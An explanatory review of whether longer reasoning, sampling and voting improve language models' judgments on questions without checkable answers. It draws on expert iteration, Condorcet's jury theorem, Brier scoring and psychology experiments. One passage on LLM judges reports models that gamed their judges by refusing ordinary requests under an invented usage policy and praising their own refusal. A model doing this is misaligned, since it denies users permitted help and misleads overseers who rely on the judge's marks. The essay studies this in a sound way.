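# Longer reasoning and AI judgment on questions without checkable answers

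## What is being asked, and how an uncheckable verdict can be scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question immediately or write out a long stretch of reasoning first. On mathematics problems, longer reasoning usually produces more correct answers, and anyone with the answer key can confirm this. People also ask models for verdicts that have no answer key, such as how good an essay is, which research plan deserves funding, or how likely a war is. Whether longer reasoning improves those verdicts is an empirical question, but it is hard to test without a key to score them against.

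Suppose a small foundation has $40,000 and two proposals to choose between. In the probe proposal, three engineers would build a lie detector for language models, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags answers that conflict with what the model has stored as true. In the replication proposal, two other researchers would re-run twenty published experiments on deception by AI systems and report how many hold up. The foundation asks a language model which one to fund. If the model has to answer immediately, it picks the probe proposal. If it can write several thousand words first, it points out that the engineers plan to draw their training and test sentences from a single list, so the classifier could score well by memorising sentences. It then picks the replication proposal. The foundation wants to know whether the second verdict is better.

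AI developers would also like to know, because of a training method called expert iteration. A developer starts with a fast model, uses it to build a slower procedure that makes better decisions, and trains the fast model to imitate those decisions. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model. Programs that play board games reached superhuman strength this way, using a search through possible continuations as the slow procedure. An amplifier is any slower procedure that is built from a model and gives better verdicts than the model's immediate answer. If long reasoning is an amplifier for research judgment, a developer could use it to improve a model's research judgment without an answer key.

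Long reasoning can change verdicts without improving them. Suppose it changes 20 verdicts in every 100. If it corrects 13 and spoils 7, the fast model has a gain of 6 points to learn. If it corrects 10 and spoils 10, the fast model learns, at some expense, to make different mistakes. Without the correct answers, these two cases look alike, because both have 20 changed verdicts, each supported by thousands of words of plausible argument.

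### Effort, long chains and many samples

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This text is called the chain of reasoning. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model, and is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most providers offer a reasoning effort setting that controls how long the model reasons, either in named steps from none to max or as a token budget.

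Named effort levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats effort as a setting specific to each model, and its preliminary tests show that token use at the same level can vary widely even within one model. On low effort, Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, correctly answered two problems from the 2025 AIME (an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999) in about 10 tokens each, too few for any reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest. It had probably seen the older answers in training and retrieved them.

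A user can increase test-time compute in two ways. Sequential scaling makes one chain of reasoning longer. Parallel sampling generates several separate answers and combines them, for instance by majority vote. The foundation could request one deliberation of 10,000 words, or ten of 1,000 words each and take a majority vote of their answers.

Many reports of parallel sampling count a problem as solved if any one of the samples is right. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) drew 80 answers to each of 186 competition problems from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. At least one answer was right on 73% of the problems at low effort, 92% at medium and 94% at high. These figures are an upper limit, reachable only if someone can pick the right answer out of the 80. In the same experiment, a vote or an automatic scorer without the answer key recovered less. When a model is choosing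 between only two proposals, 80 samples will very likely include both verdicts, and a score for being right at least once is then meaningless.

### Mathematics as the reference case

Longer reasoning still helps the models of 2026 with mathematics. *The Endless Exam* (2026) tests whether models can construct mathematical objects that meet stated conditions. Going from medium to high effort raised the mean score of GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model of that year, from 0.66 to 0.76, and that of the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.16 to 0.25. The overall score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on a different scale, dropped from 71.90 to 43.73, but 32 of its 69 high-effort responses used up the whole budget of 128,000 tokens. Because many of the constructions were never delivered, the drop is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. Gpt-oss-20b also ran into the token limit in 16% of its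 high-effort responses, but in none of its low-effort ones.

Why more reasoning should help with a proof, and when it stops helping, is the subject of Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* They split the work into discovering a strategy and executing it. Take reasoning in blocks of 200,000 tokens. Let p(k) be the probability that a workable strategy first turns up in block k, and ε(ℓ) the probability that the model then completes the proof within ℓ blocks, counting the block of discovery as the first. The probability of a finished proof within K blocks is

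s(K) = p(1)·ε(K) + p(2)·ε(K−1) + … + p(K)·ε(1).

Suppose each block independently has the same chance q of producing the idea, and the model always finishes in the block where it finds it. The chance of success over B blocks is then 1 − (1 − q)^B, whether they form one long attempt or B short ones. If ideas are rare and execution takes several blocks, one long attempt does better because it leaves the model room to finish after finding an idea.

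To measure execution alone, Hasan and colleagues gave the models a correct strategy of at most 25 words for each of 57 olympiad-level problems, with three runs per problem. GPT-5.5 solved 162 of the 171 runs within one block, which left little room for extra length to help. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 113 within one block and 153 within eight. Without the hint, GPT-5.5 solved 81% of attempts within one block and Opus solved 52%. On the newer 35 problems, 48 Opus runs were still unsolved after three blocks. One more block solved 3 of them, and one more block with the short hint solved 20. Much of what these runs lacked was an idea, which further reasoning seldom supplied.

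In the long runs of the same experiments, the models alternated between criticising and revising their own proofs, and after ten rounds they could stop once two criticisms in a row had found no gap. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 stopped this way in 38 of its 171 unaided runs without ever having produced a passing proof. GPT-5.4 did so in 22, Opus in 4 and GPT-5.5 in none. The grader that caught these failures was itself a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it agreed with a panel of olympiad medallists on whether a proof counted as solved in 48 of 50 cases. The foundation has no such grader to catch the error if a model wrongly concludes that the replication proposal should be funded and finds no further objection.

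Researchers have suspected for a few years that mathematics might be a special case. *To CoT or not to CoT*, a 2024 survey by Sprague and colleagues, pooled results from more than 100 papers and added tests on 14 models. It found that written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT), brought large gains on mathematical and symbolic tasks and small ones elsewhere. These results are now dated, since most of the models reasoned because they were prompted to, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length. Nearly all of the tasks also had known answers, so the survey leaves open how reasoning affects a verdict on two research proposals.

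### What models manage with no written reasoning

Gains from long reasoning are measured against the immediate answer, which has become much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. That is the best result at any effort setting, but OpenAI also says the model can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor.

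A common measure is the time horizon, the length of problem, in minutes of human work, that a model solves half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes on mathematics without written reasoning, and found that the figure had been doubling every nine months. For GPT-6 Astra, on a broader mix of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour. That range is uncertain because Astra was nearly perfect on ten of the task sets, which left too few failures to fit a curve. The paper therefore added ten imaginary sets of longer problems and assumed a score of zero on them. Without these sets, the best estimate is two and a half hours. The raw scores are easier to trust. On competition mathematics with no written reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 39% right and Astra 77%. Adding the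 counting numbers up to 500 after the question raised Astra's score by about another 12 points. Counting numbers contain no argument, so some of the benefit of longer text may come from the extra computation, regardless of what the text says.

A LessWrong forum post by Subramani shows roughly where this ability runs out. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after. Astra, with no reasoning tokens, was right every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. Astra's score fell to 70% when Subramani replaced "Belgrade" with a description, the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube. It fell to 62% when he then described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when he finally described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. Subramani's rough summary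 is that Astra can manage four or five linked steps and Sol two or three. The tests were informal, with 24 prompts and 20 to 50 tries each, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

The software around a model can also affect its score more than its effort setting does. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on a set of interactive puzzles, Astra scored 35% with effort set to none, 17.5% at low and 63% at max when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that preserved its reasoning state between requests, the setting made almost no difference, and Astra scored 97% at none and just under 100% at high.

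All this makes small gains harder to interpret. It takes perhaps two or three steps of inference to see that a single list of sentences spoils the probe proposal's test, and a model of Astra's generation may well complete those steps before it writes anything. If long reasoning then adds little, deliberation may be useless for such questions, or the model may already have done most of it in reaching its quick verdict.

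### Degrees of unverifiability

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "non-verifiable" for domains in which nobody can directly check the correctness or quality of an output. Here, an unverifiable question is one whose answer nobody can check when the verdict is given, and perhaps never. Such questions can be of very different kinds, and the foundation's choice contains several of them.

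Will the replication team publish within two years? The foundation can find out by waiting. Forecasts are unverifiable only for a time.

Someone would have to build the lie detector to find out whether it beats a simple baseline on sentences it has never seen, which would take three months and $40,000. Much of what people call research judgment is guessing the results of experiments that are too expensive to run just to check the guess.

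If the question is whether the probe proposal contains an error, anyone can check a "yes" that identifies the error. Once a reader points to the single list of sentences, confirming the problem takes a minute. Nobody can confirm in the same way that the proposal has no other flaws, so a judge who finds nothing may be right or careless.

No date, budget or inspection can settle whether a working lie detector is worth more to the world than an honest count of failed experiments. People who agree on every fact can still rank the two differently because their tastes or values differ.

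The verdict "fund the replication proposal" combines all of these. Longer reasoning might improve the search for errors but leave the value judgments unchanged, and a single accuracy score would not show the difference.

### Four yardsticks and their weaknesses

Whatever stands in for the missing answer key is a yardstick. Researchers use four: a later outcome, expert opinion, a planted answer, and coherence.

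A later outcome is the most convincing of them because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If the verdict is a probability, the standard measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. Suppose the model gives the replication team a 0.8 chance of publishing within two years. If the team publishes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 every time. Forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. The Brier score therefore rewards calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It also rewards telling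 likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone does not require. A forecaster who gives every proposal the average success rate is calibrated but doesn't help a foundation choose between proposals.

The second term in that formula, p(1 − p), is luck, and no amount of reasoning removes it. It can easily be much larger than the difference in score between a quick answer and a long deliberation. If the true chance is 0.7, a quick answer of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.22, and a long deliberation that arrives at exactly 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. An experimenter would need around 340 independent questions of the same sort for that gap to be two standard errors from zero. Outcomes also come late, and if the experimenter uses old questions to avoid the wait, the answers may have been in the model's training data. When the choice is between proposals, usually only the winner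 gets the money, so nobody learns what the loser would have done with it.

Expert opinion is quicker to collect. The experimenter asks specialists to rank pairs of proposals, as the TASTE benchmark does for AI safety research, and counts how often the model agrees. But experts disagree, which limits how high any judge can score, and they follow the same fashions. If most specialists overrate lie detectors, a model that rates them accurately loses marks. Agreement with experts is therefore better evidence that a model is approaching their level of judgment than that it has surpassed it.

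Experts are also expensive, so some experimenters use a stronger model instead. Liu and colleagues took gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in the sampling study, as their "gold standard", trained smaller judges on its verdicts, and then trained other models to earn high marks from those judges. Some of the resulting models learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note assessing the refusal as appropriate. The gold-standard model gave these answers high marks. So did GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate public benchmark, where one small model using this trick won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A human reader would presumably have rejected the answers. The gold-standard model had been a fair judge of ordinary answers but failed on answers from models trained to score well, and the same could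 happen when a judge is used for expert iteration.

With a planted answer, the experimenter decides the correct verdict in advance. One could take a sound version of the probe proposal, with separate lists for training and testing, merge the lists, and see whether the judge objects. This gives a definite right answer on material that otherwise has none, and it can supply as many test cases as needed. But experimenters can plant only flaws they have thought of and know how to insert. These tend to be local and clear-cut, and a judge may be very good at finding them and still be very bad at telling a dull project from an important one. Real proposals also have flaws of their own, and a judge that reports one may be marked down for a false alarm.

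Coherence can be scored without an outside answer by checking a judge's verdicts against one another. A model that prefers the replication proposal should still prefer it when it reads the two proposals in the opposite order. Its probabilities for "publishes within two years" and "does not publish within two years" should add up to 1. If it ranks the replication proposal above the probe and the probe above some third plan, it should also rank the replication proposal above the third. A judge that fails such checks must be wrong somewhere, even on questions of taste and value. Passing is much weaker evidence of good judgment, because a judge that ignores merit and always picks the longer proposal also gives the same verdict in either order and ranks any set of proposals without contradiction.

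## Theory: when more thinking should improve a judgment

The best-understood way to improve a judgment with more thinking is the search that board-game programs use.

### How search corrects a fast player

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with stones. The fast player, the apprentice, is a neural network that proposes a move immediately. The slow player, the expert, is a tree search that plays out thousands of possible continuations and picks the move it has explored most. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself, the expert finds better moves for the resulting positions, and a new apprentice learns to imitate those moves. The new apprentice then guides the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert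 stronger too.

A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, while doubling the number of continuations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices, playing without any search, beat experts from earlier in training. Anthony and colleagues write that each round is limited by how closely the new apprentice imitates the expert and by how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice, since even perfect imitation of an equally strong expert would bring no improvement.

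Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues independently developed DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which uses the same loop (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). For any position, its network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. During training, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations before each move. At every branch, it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average estimated outcome of the continuations through that move so far. U is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search uses them.

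Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 20%. The search starts mostly with A. If A's continuations keep reaching positions that the network rates as bad, A's average falls, and since its bonus has been shrinking too, the search switches to B. It may end up trying B 1,100 times and A 300 times. The network then learns to prefer B in positions like this one. The final network was rated 3,055 when it played its first choice without searching and 5,185 when it searched. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning three games in four.

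The same network judges the positions at the ends of the simulated continuations, so the information the search adds comes from the rules of Go rather than from a stronger player. The program applies these rules exactly, so it gets the correct resulting position for every move it considers. Trouble that is hard to foresee five moves ahead is easier to recognise once it is on the board. Every game also ends in a real win or loss, and the network is trained on these results to estimate who will win. If it systematically overrates some kind of position, it loses games from such positions and training lowers the estimate. As a further safeguard, Silver and colleagues made each new network play 400 games against the current best, and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of them.

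A chain of reasoning about the foundation's choice has neither exact rules nor real results to check it against. The model might write that the engineers will have a working lie detector by spring, that other laboratories will then adopt it, and that deception will become easier to catch. No rulebook determines whether one step follows from another, and the last step is just another of the model's opinions, whereas a Go game ends with a score. A model that overrates lie detectors can do so at both the start and the end of the chain. *DIANOIA* (2026), a theoretical and experimental study of groups of AI agents, classifies tasks by how well an outside check can identify the right answer. Running a program against tests gives a complete check, but many open-ended tasks have no outside check and leave only weak signals from the models themselves. Any improvement from thinking on those tasks has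 to come from something other than exact rules and real results.

### Thinking without new evidence

A person who thinks for an hour in an empty room learns nothing new about the outside world but may still reach a better answer. Thinking can improve the answer in three ways: the person can work out consequences of what they already know, recall relevant facts, or cancel out random errors.

Suppose the replication proposal allows six months for two researchers to complete twenty experiments. Each researcher then has about two and a half weeks per experiment. This follows from three numbers in the proposal, but a reader may not notice it before doing the division. Mathematics consists entirely of consequences like this. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) contrasts mathematics with court trials. Logical facts settle whether a mathematical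 conjecture is true, whereas all the evidence in a trial, correctly interpreted, may be inconclusive. Enough thought could therefore in principle lead a mathematician to the truth, but it can lead a juror only to what the evidence supports.

Longer reasoning can also help a model recall relevant things it read during training. A model may have read about classifiers that scored well on one set of sentences and failed on another, but not recall this when asked "which proposal is better?" Once its reasoning mentions the single list of sentences, it can recall those failures and take them into account in its verdict. Recall could help a lot, because language models have read so much. It could also be one-sided, if a model that leans towards the probe proposal mostly recalls lie detectors that worked. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) raises the further concern that reasoning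 which succeeds by recalling beliefs from training would have limited use in real tasks, where the particulars of the case matter.

Random error arises because models choose their words partly by chance, so the same model can recommend the probe proposal on one run and the replication proposal on the next. Repeating the question and combining the answers can cancel some of this variation, and the theory gives exact numbers for this effect.

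### Voting removes noise and leaves bias

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out what happens when people vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If n voters, an odd number, are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If 11 votes are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such votes it is right about 98% of the time. If the votes are each right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

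The calculation assumes independence, which separate samples from a model may lack even when each is generated without access to the others. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that voters who never communicate may still not be independent, because they may have seen the same evidence and learned the same concepts. Samples from one model similarly share the wording of the question and everything the model learned in training.

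Suppose a model is right 60% of the time overall. On three quarters of the questions, each sample has a 70% chance of being right. On the other quarter, something misleads the model, and each sample has only a 30% chance. A majority vote of 11 samples is right on 92% of the ordinary questions and 8% of the misleading ones, or 71% overall. As the number of samples grows, overall accuracy approaches 75%. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved more generally that as a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading.

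Shared influences don't always impose such a limit. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly, if shared influences only make the votes noisier and every voter stays more likely right than wrong on every question. The limit appears when a shared influence pulls the voters' chance of being right below 50% on some questions.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the shared part of the error in numerical estimates. They gave 15 open models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that can only be estimated roughly, and collected 2.51 million answers. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part specific to the single answer. Averaging N answers divides the variance of the specific part by N but does not change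 the common part.

The common part made up 91% of the variance in the median model, so thirty answers carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with 74% to 79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Three rounds removed 93% of the disagreement but almost none of the common error. Most of the models were small, and all ran with their thinking modes off, so the 91% may not hold for the leading models of 2026. But averaging can't remove a common error from any model.

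Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five ways of combining answers to yes-or-no questions, with 25 samples from each of five open models. No method consistently beat a single sample across four sets of questions. On a small set from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, accuracy was 5.7%, far worse than guessing, partly because the exam's creators had screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer. On forecasting questions, every method scored at chance. This is weaker evidence against voting than it looks, because if each vote is right half the time, Condorcet's formula gives the majority a one-half chance of being right for any number of votes. The result suggests that these models had little skill on those questions, but it doesn't show how voting would affect forecasters with some skill.

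The evidence is mixed on whether polling different models helps. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing the answer that different models agreed on beat majority voting over one model's samples by 20 points on the 2024 AIME. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. The answer format probably explains some of the difference. An AIME answer can be any of 1,000 numbers, so mistaken models often disagree, and the right answer can win with 30% of the votes. On the law questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In a choice between two proposals, every mistaken vote goes to the same wrong answer.

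Different models can also share habits unrelated to knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of random characters and made them pick one of four letters. There was no right answer, but the choices of some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35.

One long chain of reasoning doesn't average out noise automatically, and it may add some. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, describe a model's possible answers as a bell curve and the reward for an answer as a second bell curve, centred on the best answer. If d is the distance between the two centres and S is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is proportional to

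(1/√S)·exp(−d²/2S),

which is largest when S = d². A model that aims far from the best answer therefore benefits, up to a point, from scattering its answers more widely, because some land near the target by luck. Beyond that point, or if the model was already aiming well, more scatter hurts.

Ghosal and colleagues made small models keep reasoning about mathematics problems by inserting the word "Wait" whenever they tried to stop. The answers became more scattered, and accuracy rose and then fell. Taking a majority vote over several shorter chains gave higher accuracy for the same number of tokens. Their theory assumes that extra thinking only makes answers more scattered, which can't be right for a chain that discovers a real flaw. But it shows that accuracy can rise for a while even if the reasoning doesn't improve.

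### Producing an answer and checking one

A majority vote can also overrule the few readings that find a flaw. Suppose the model notices the single list of sentences in 20% of quick readings of the probe proposal and recommends the probe in the rest. A majority of 11 readings will then reject the proposal about 1% of the time, but the model will notice the list in at least one of them 91% of the time (1 − 0.8^11). If the model can recognise a sound objection, it should follow the reading that found the flaw instead of the vote.

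This works because producing a good answer can be much harder than checking it. A long chain of reasoning can take advantage of the same difference by proposing objections one after another and keeping only those that hold up when checked. Without a reliable check, the extra candidates help little. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not identify which one.

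The value of a check depends on how often it accepts wrong answers. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a check accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers are right. A second check of the same quality would raise this to 93% if its errors were independent of the first's, but would leave it at 82% if it made the same mistakes.

Language models that act as checkers share many of their mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies eight LLM judges, which are language models used here to mark solutions to mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges did no better on average than a single call. The highest attainable share of accepted answers that were right was 0.717 in one case and 0.718 in the other. On 61% of the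 problems, the majority did worse. Condorcet's formula explains this, since if a single call accepts a wrong answer more than half the time, a majority of nine will accept it even more often.

A model that checks its own work is also likely to repeat the error that produced the answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote candidate answers to seven sets of questions and then tried to pick the best. Choosing by agreement among other models gave better answers on all seven sets. These questions had definite answers. With research proposals, how much easier it is to check an objection than to think of it probably varies. The objection about the single list of sentences is easy to confirm, but "this project won't matter in five years" is about as hard to check as it was to think of.

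### What a change of mind is worth

For verdicts that take the form of a probability, it is possible to calculate how much thinking should improve the score. The calculation starts from the martingale property: a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind. Suppose a model gives the replication team a 0.5 chance of publishing within two years, and expects that further thought will move it to 0.7. Then it already has reason to say 0.7. It can expect to change its mind, but the possible rises and falls have to balance. If p₀ is the probability before thinking and p₁ the probability afterwards, then

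E[p₁ | p₀] = p₀,

where E stands for the average over everything the thinking might turn up. He and colleagues have turned this property into a test of language models.

Now suppose the reasoner is calibrated both before and after thinking. The expected Brier score of a calibrated probability p is p(1 − p), the part due to luck. The expected gain from thinking is therefore

p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)] = E[p₁²] − p₀² = E[(p₁ − p₀)²].

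Both steps rely on p₁ equaling p₀ on average. A calibrated reasoner's expected improvement equals the mean squared size of its updates. This follows from a result that Augenblick and Rabin (2019) proved in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. For any series of rational updates, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in p(1 − p).

A reasoner that starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance has an expected score of 0.25 before thinking. If the moves track the truth, so that the event happens 70% of the time after a move to 0.7 and 30% after a move to 0.3, the expected score improves to 0.21. The gain of 0.04 is the square of the size of the move, 0.2. If the moves are unrelated to the truth, the event still happens half the time after either move, and the expected score worsens by the same amount, to 0.29.

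Thinking can also leave the expected score unchanged. If the event happens 60% of the time after a move to 0.7 and 40% after a move to 0.3, the expected score is 0.1² + 0.24 = 0.25, the same as before. The thinking uncovered real information, but the reasoner moved twice as far as that information justified, which cancelled the benefit. People also overshoot, though by less. Augenblick and Rabin studied how more than 3,000 forecasters changed their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasters moved about 20% more, in squared terms, than their falling uncertainty justified.

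The gain depends on the square of the update, so small revisions help very little. A calibrated reasoner that moves from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45 improves its expected score by only 0.0025.

Applying these results to thinking without new evidence takes some care. An ideal Bayesian, a reasoner that always follows the rules of probability, would gain nothing from thinking because it has already drawn every consequence of what it knows. Real reasoners have not, and what they find by thinking can act as evidence, because they don't know beforehand whether a search for flaws will find one. But their first answers may also be consistently wrong in one direction. If a model's quick forecasts are always too optimistic about deadlines, an outsider can predict that careful thought will lower them, which would improve them. A predictable change of mind means that either the first answer or the revision is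 flawed, but doesn't show which. Unpredictable changes aren't necessarily improvements either, since the useless moves from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3 have no predictable direction.

### What the theory predicts

Thinking should help most where a model can notice an error by checking what it has written or read. For the foundation, longer reasoning should help more with finding the single list of sentences or an impossible timetable than with deciding which project is worth more. Experiments with planted flaws should therefore show larger gains than experiments that ask which of two sound projects is more important.

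The information a model has should limit how much reasoning can improve its judgment. Even a perfect reasoner, using everything the model has read and remembers, would be unsure of many outcomes, and no amount of thought can be expected to beat that reasoner's Brier score. Gains should therefore level off as reasoning gets longer, and models with better immediate answers should have less to gain. A relevant news article raises the limit itself, so it could easily improve a forecast more than several thousand words of deliberation.

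More thinking can do harm when the model's first judgment is biased. Voting makes the model give the wrong answer more consistently, and a long chain of reasoning could do the same by collecting arguments for one side. Either way, the model would probably look more certain, and a developer who repeatedly trained it on its own majority verdicts could make the error permanent. An average score can hide this harm. In the example with two kinds of question, voting raised overall accuracy from 60% to 71% but lowered accuracy on the misleading questions from 30% to 8%.

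## Experiments where thinking longer lowers accuracy, in people and in models

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Students who analysed their reasons and students who rated every attribute of every course both ended up further from expert opinion than those who did neither.

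Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each of the two results. Looking for reasons can lead people to base their choices on criteria that don't deserve attention. Rating many attributes makes the options look more alike. A language model could make either mistake with the foundation's proposals. It might write at length about one proposal's tidy budget because that is easy to discuss, or list a dozen merits of each proposal and conclude that they are about equally good.

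The well-known jam experiment is fairly weak evidence. The sample was small, and students' ratings were judged against those of experts, although a student who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that thinking about reasons can change people's attitudes without doing any harm. Their case for harm assumes that people often form satisfactory preferences without analyzing their reasons, so deliberation is likely to do less harm where quick judgments are poor.

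In a 2004 study by the psychologist Dijksterhuis, people saw a rapid series of statements about four apartments and had to choose the best one. Those who spent the next few minutes on an unrelated task chose better than those who spent them thinking about the decision. Dijksterhuis claimed this was because unconscious thought can handle more information.

In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) tested the theory that people choose better after a distraction than after deliberating. They tested 399 students under the conditions that the theory's supporters had found most favourable. Each student saw 48 statements about four cars or apartments, each statement for 2.5 seconds. The best option had nine desirable properties out of twelve, the worst had three, and the other two had six. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after three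 minutes of word-search puzzles. Students chose no better after the puzzles. The researchers also pooled the earlier experiments and found an advantage for distraction only in the small ones. Each person in such an experiment usually makes a single choice, so luck can easily produce a difference between two small groups.

Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, had already failed to reproduce the effect with smaller groups. Their participants needed only about 30 seconds to decide, and seemed to choose better when they could stop then than when they had to keep thinking for several minutes. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found no benefit from distraction in medical decisions, for experts or novices. Some early experiments may have made deliberation look bad by forcing people to continue after they had finished,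 and several experiments on models have the same weakness.

### Experts and the clock

Moxley and colleagues gave expert chess players complex positions and varied how long they could deliberate before choosing a move. The results suggested that even experts, who have the best quick judgments, were better off thinking, according to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (2012).

The benefit of thinking longer probably depends on the kind of judgment. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) compared tactical chess positions, which depend on the next few moves, with strategic ones, which depend on long-term plans. Weaker players had more trouble with the tactical positions, especially under time pressure. Players can work out tactics step by step, so time should matter most there. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) found that greater expertise made intuition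 more effective relative to analysis on tasks that people can't easily break into steps, such as making judgments about basketball and telling real designer handbags from fakes. Judging research involves both kinds of work. A reviewer can calculate whether a timetable is possible, but may recognise a promising idea by intuition.

Records of real chess games seem to contradict Moxley's result. The news site Silicon Canals describes a study that removed the first 15 moves by each player, which often come from memory, and compared the rest with the first choice of Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Quicker moves were more likely to match it. The researchers tried to control for easy positions, which produce quick, good moves. But a player who can't find a good move also keeps looking, so slow moves will include many from positions that this particular player found hard. Moxley and colleagues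 avoided this problem by setting the thinking time themselves. The same difference in method matters a great deal in the experiments on models.

### Tasks borrowed from psychology

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six tasks where verbal thinking had made people perform worse. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. Reasoning clearly lowered their performance on three of the tasks.

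One of them uses an artificial grammar, a hidden set of rules that generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 valid strings and decides whether a new string follows the same rules. Half of the new strings do, and the other half have one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%. People can often tell the difference without being able to state the rules, and in some experiments they do worse if they try to state them. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 87.5% when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. The paper's most quoted figure is a gap of 36 points between GPT-4o's immediate answers and those of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. That comparison is less informative because the models differ and the experimenters could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning.

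In another task, the model sees a face and has to pick the same person from five pictures. All five fit the same description of age, hair and eye colour, so a verbal description doesn't help. All six models did worse when they reasoned, though one model's drop could be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%.

In the third task, a model has to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback after each guess and up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicts the label for eight of the ten vehicles, and each vehicle has a unique licence plate. GPT-4o learned all ten labels in 2.9 passes on average when it answered immediately, but took 12.5 when it reasoned first, typically getting stuck at eight correct. It seems to have preferred looking for a general rule with exceptions over using the exact answers already in the conversation. When explicitly told to match licence plates,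 it did as well with reasoning as it had when answering immediately.

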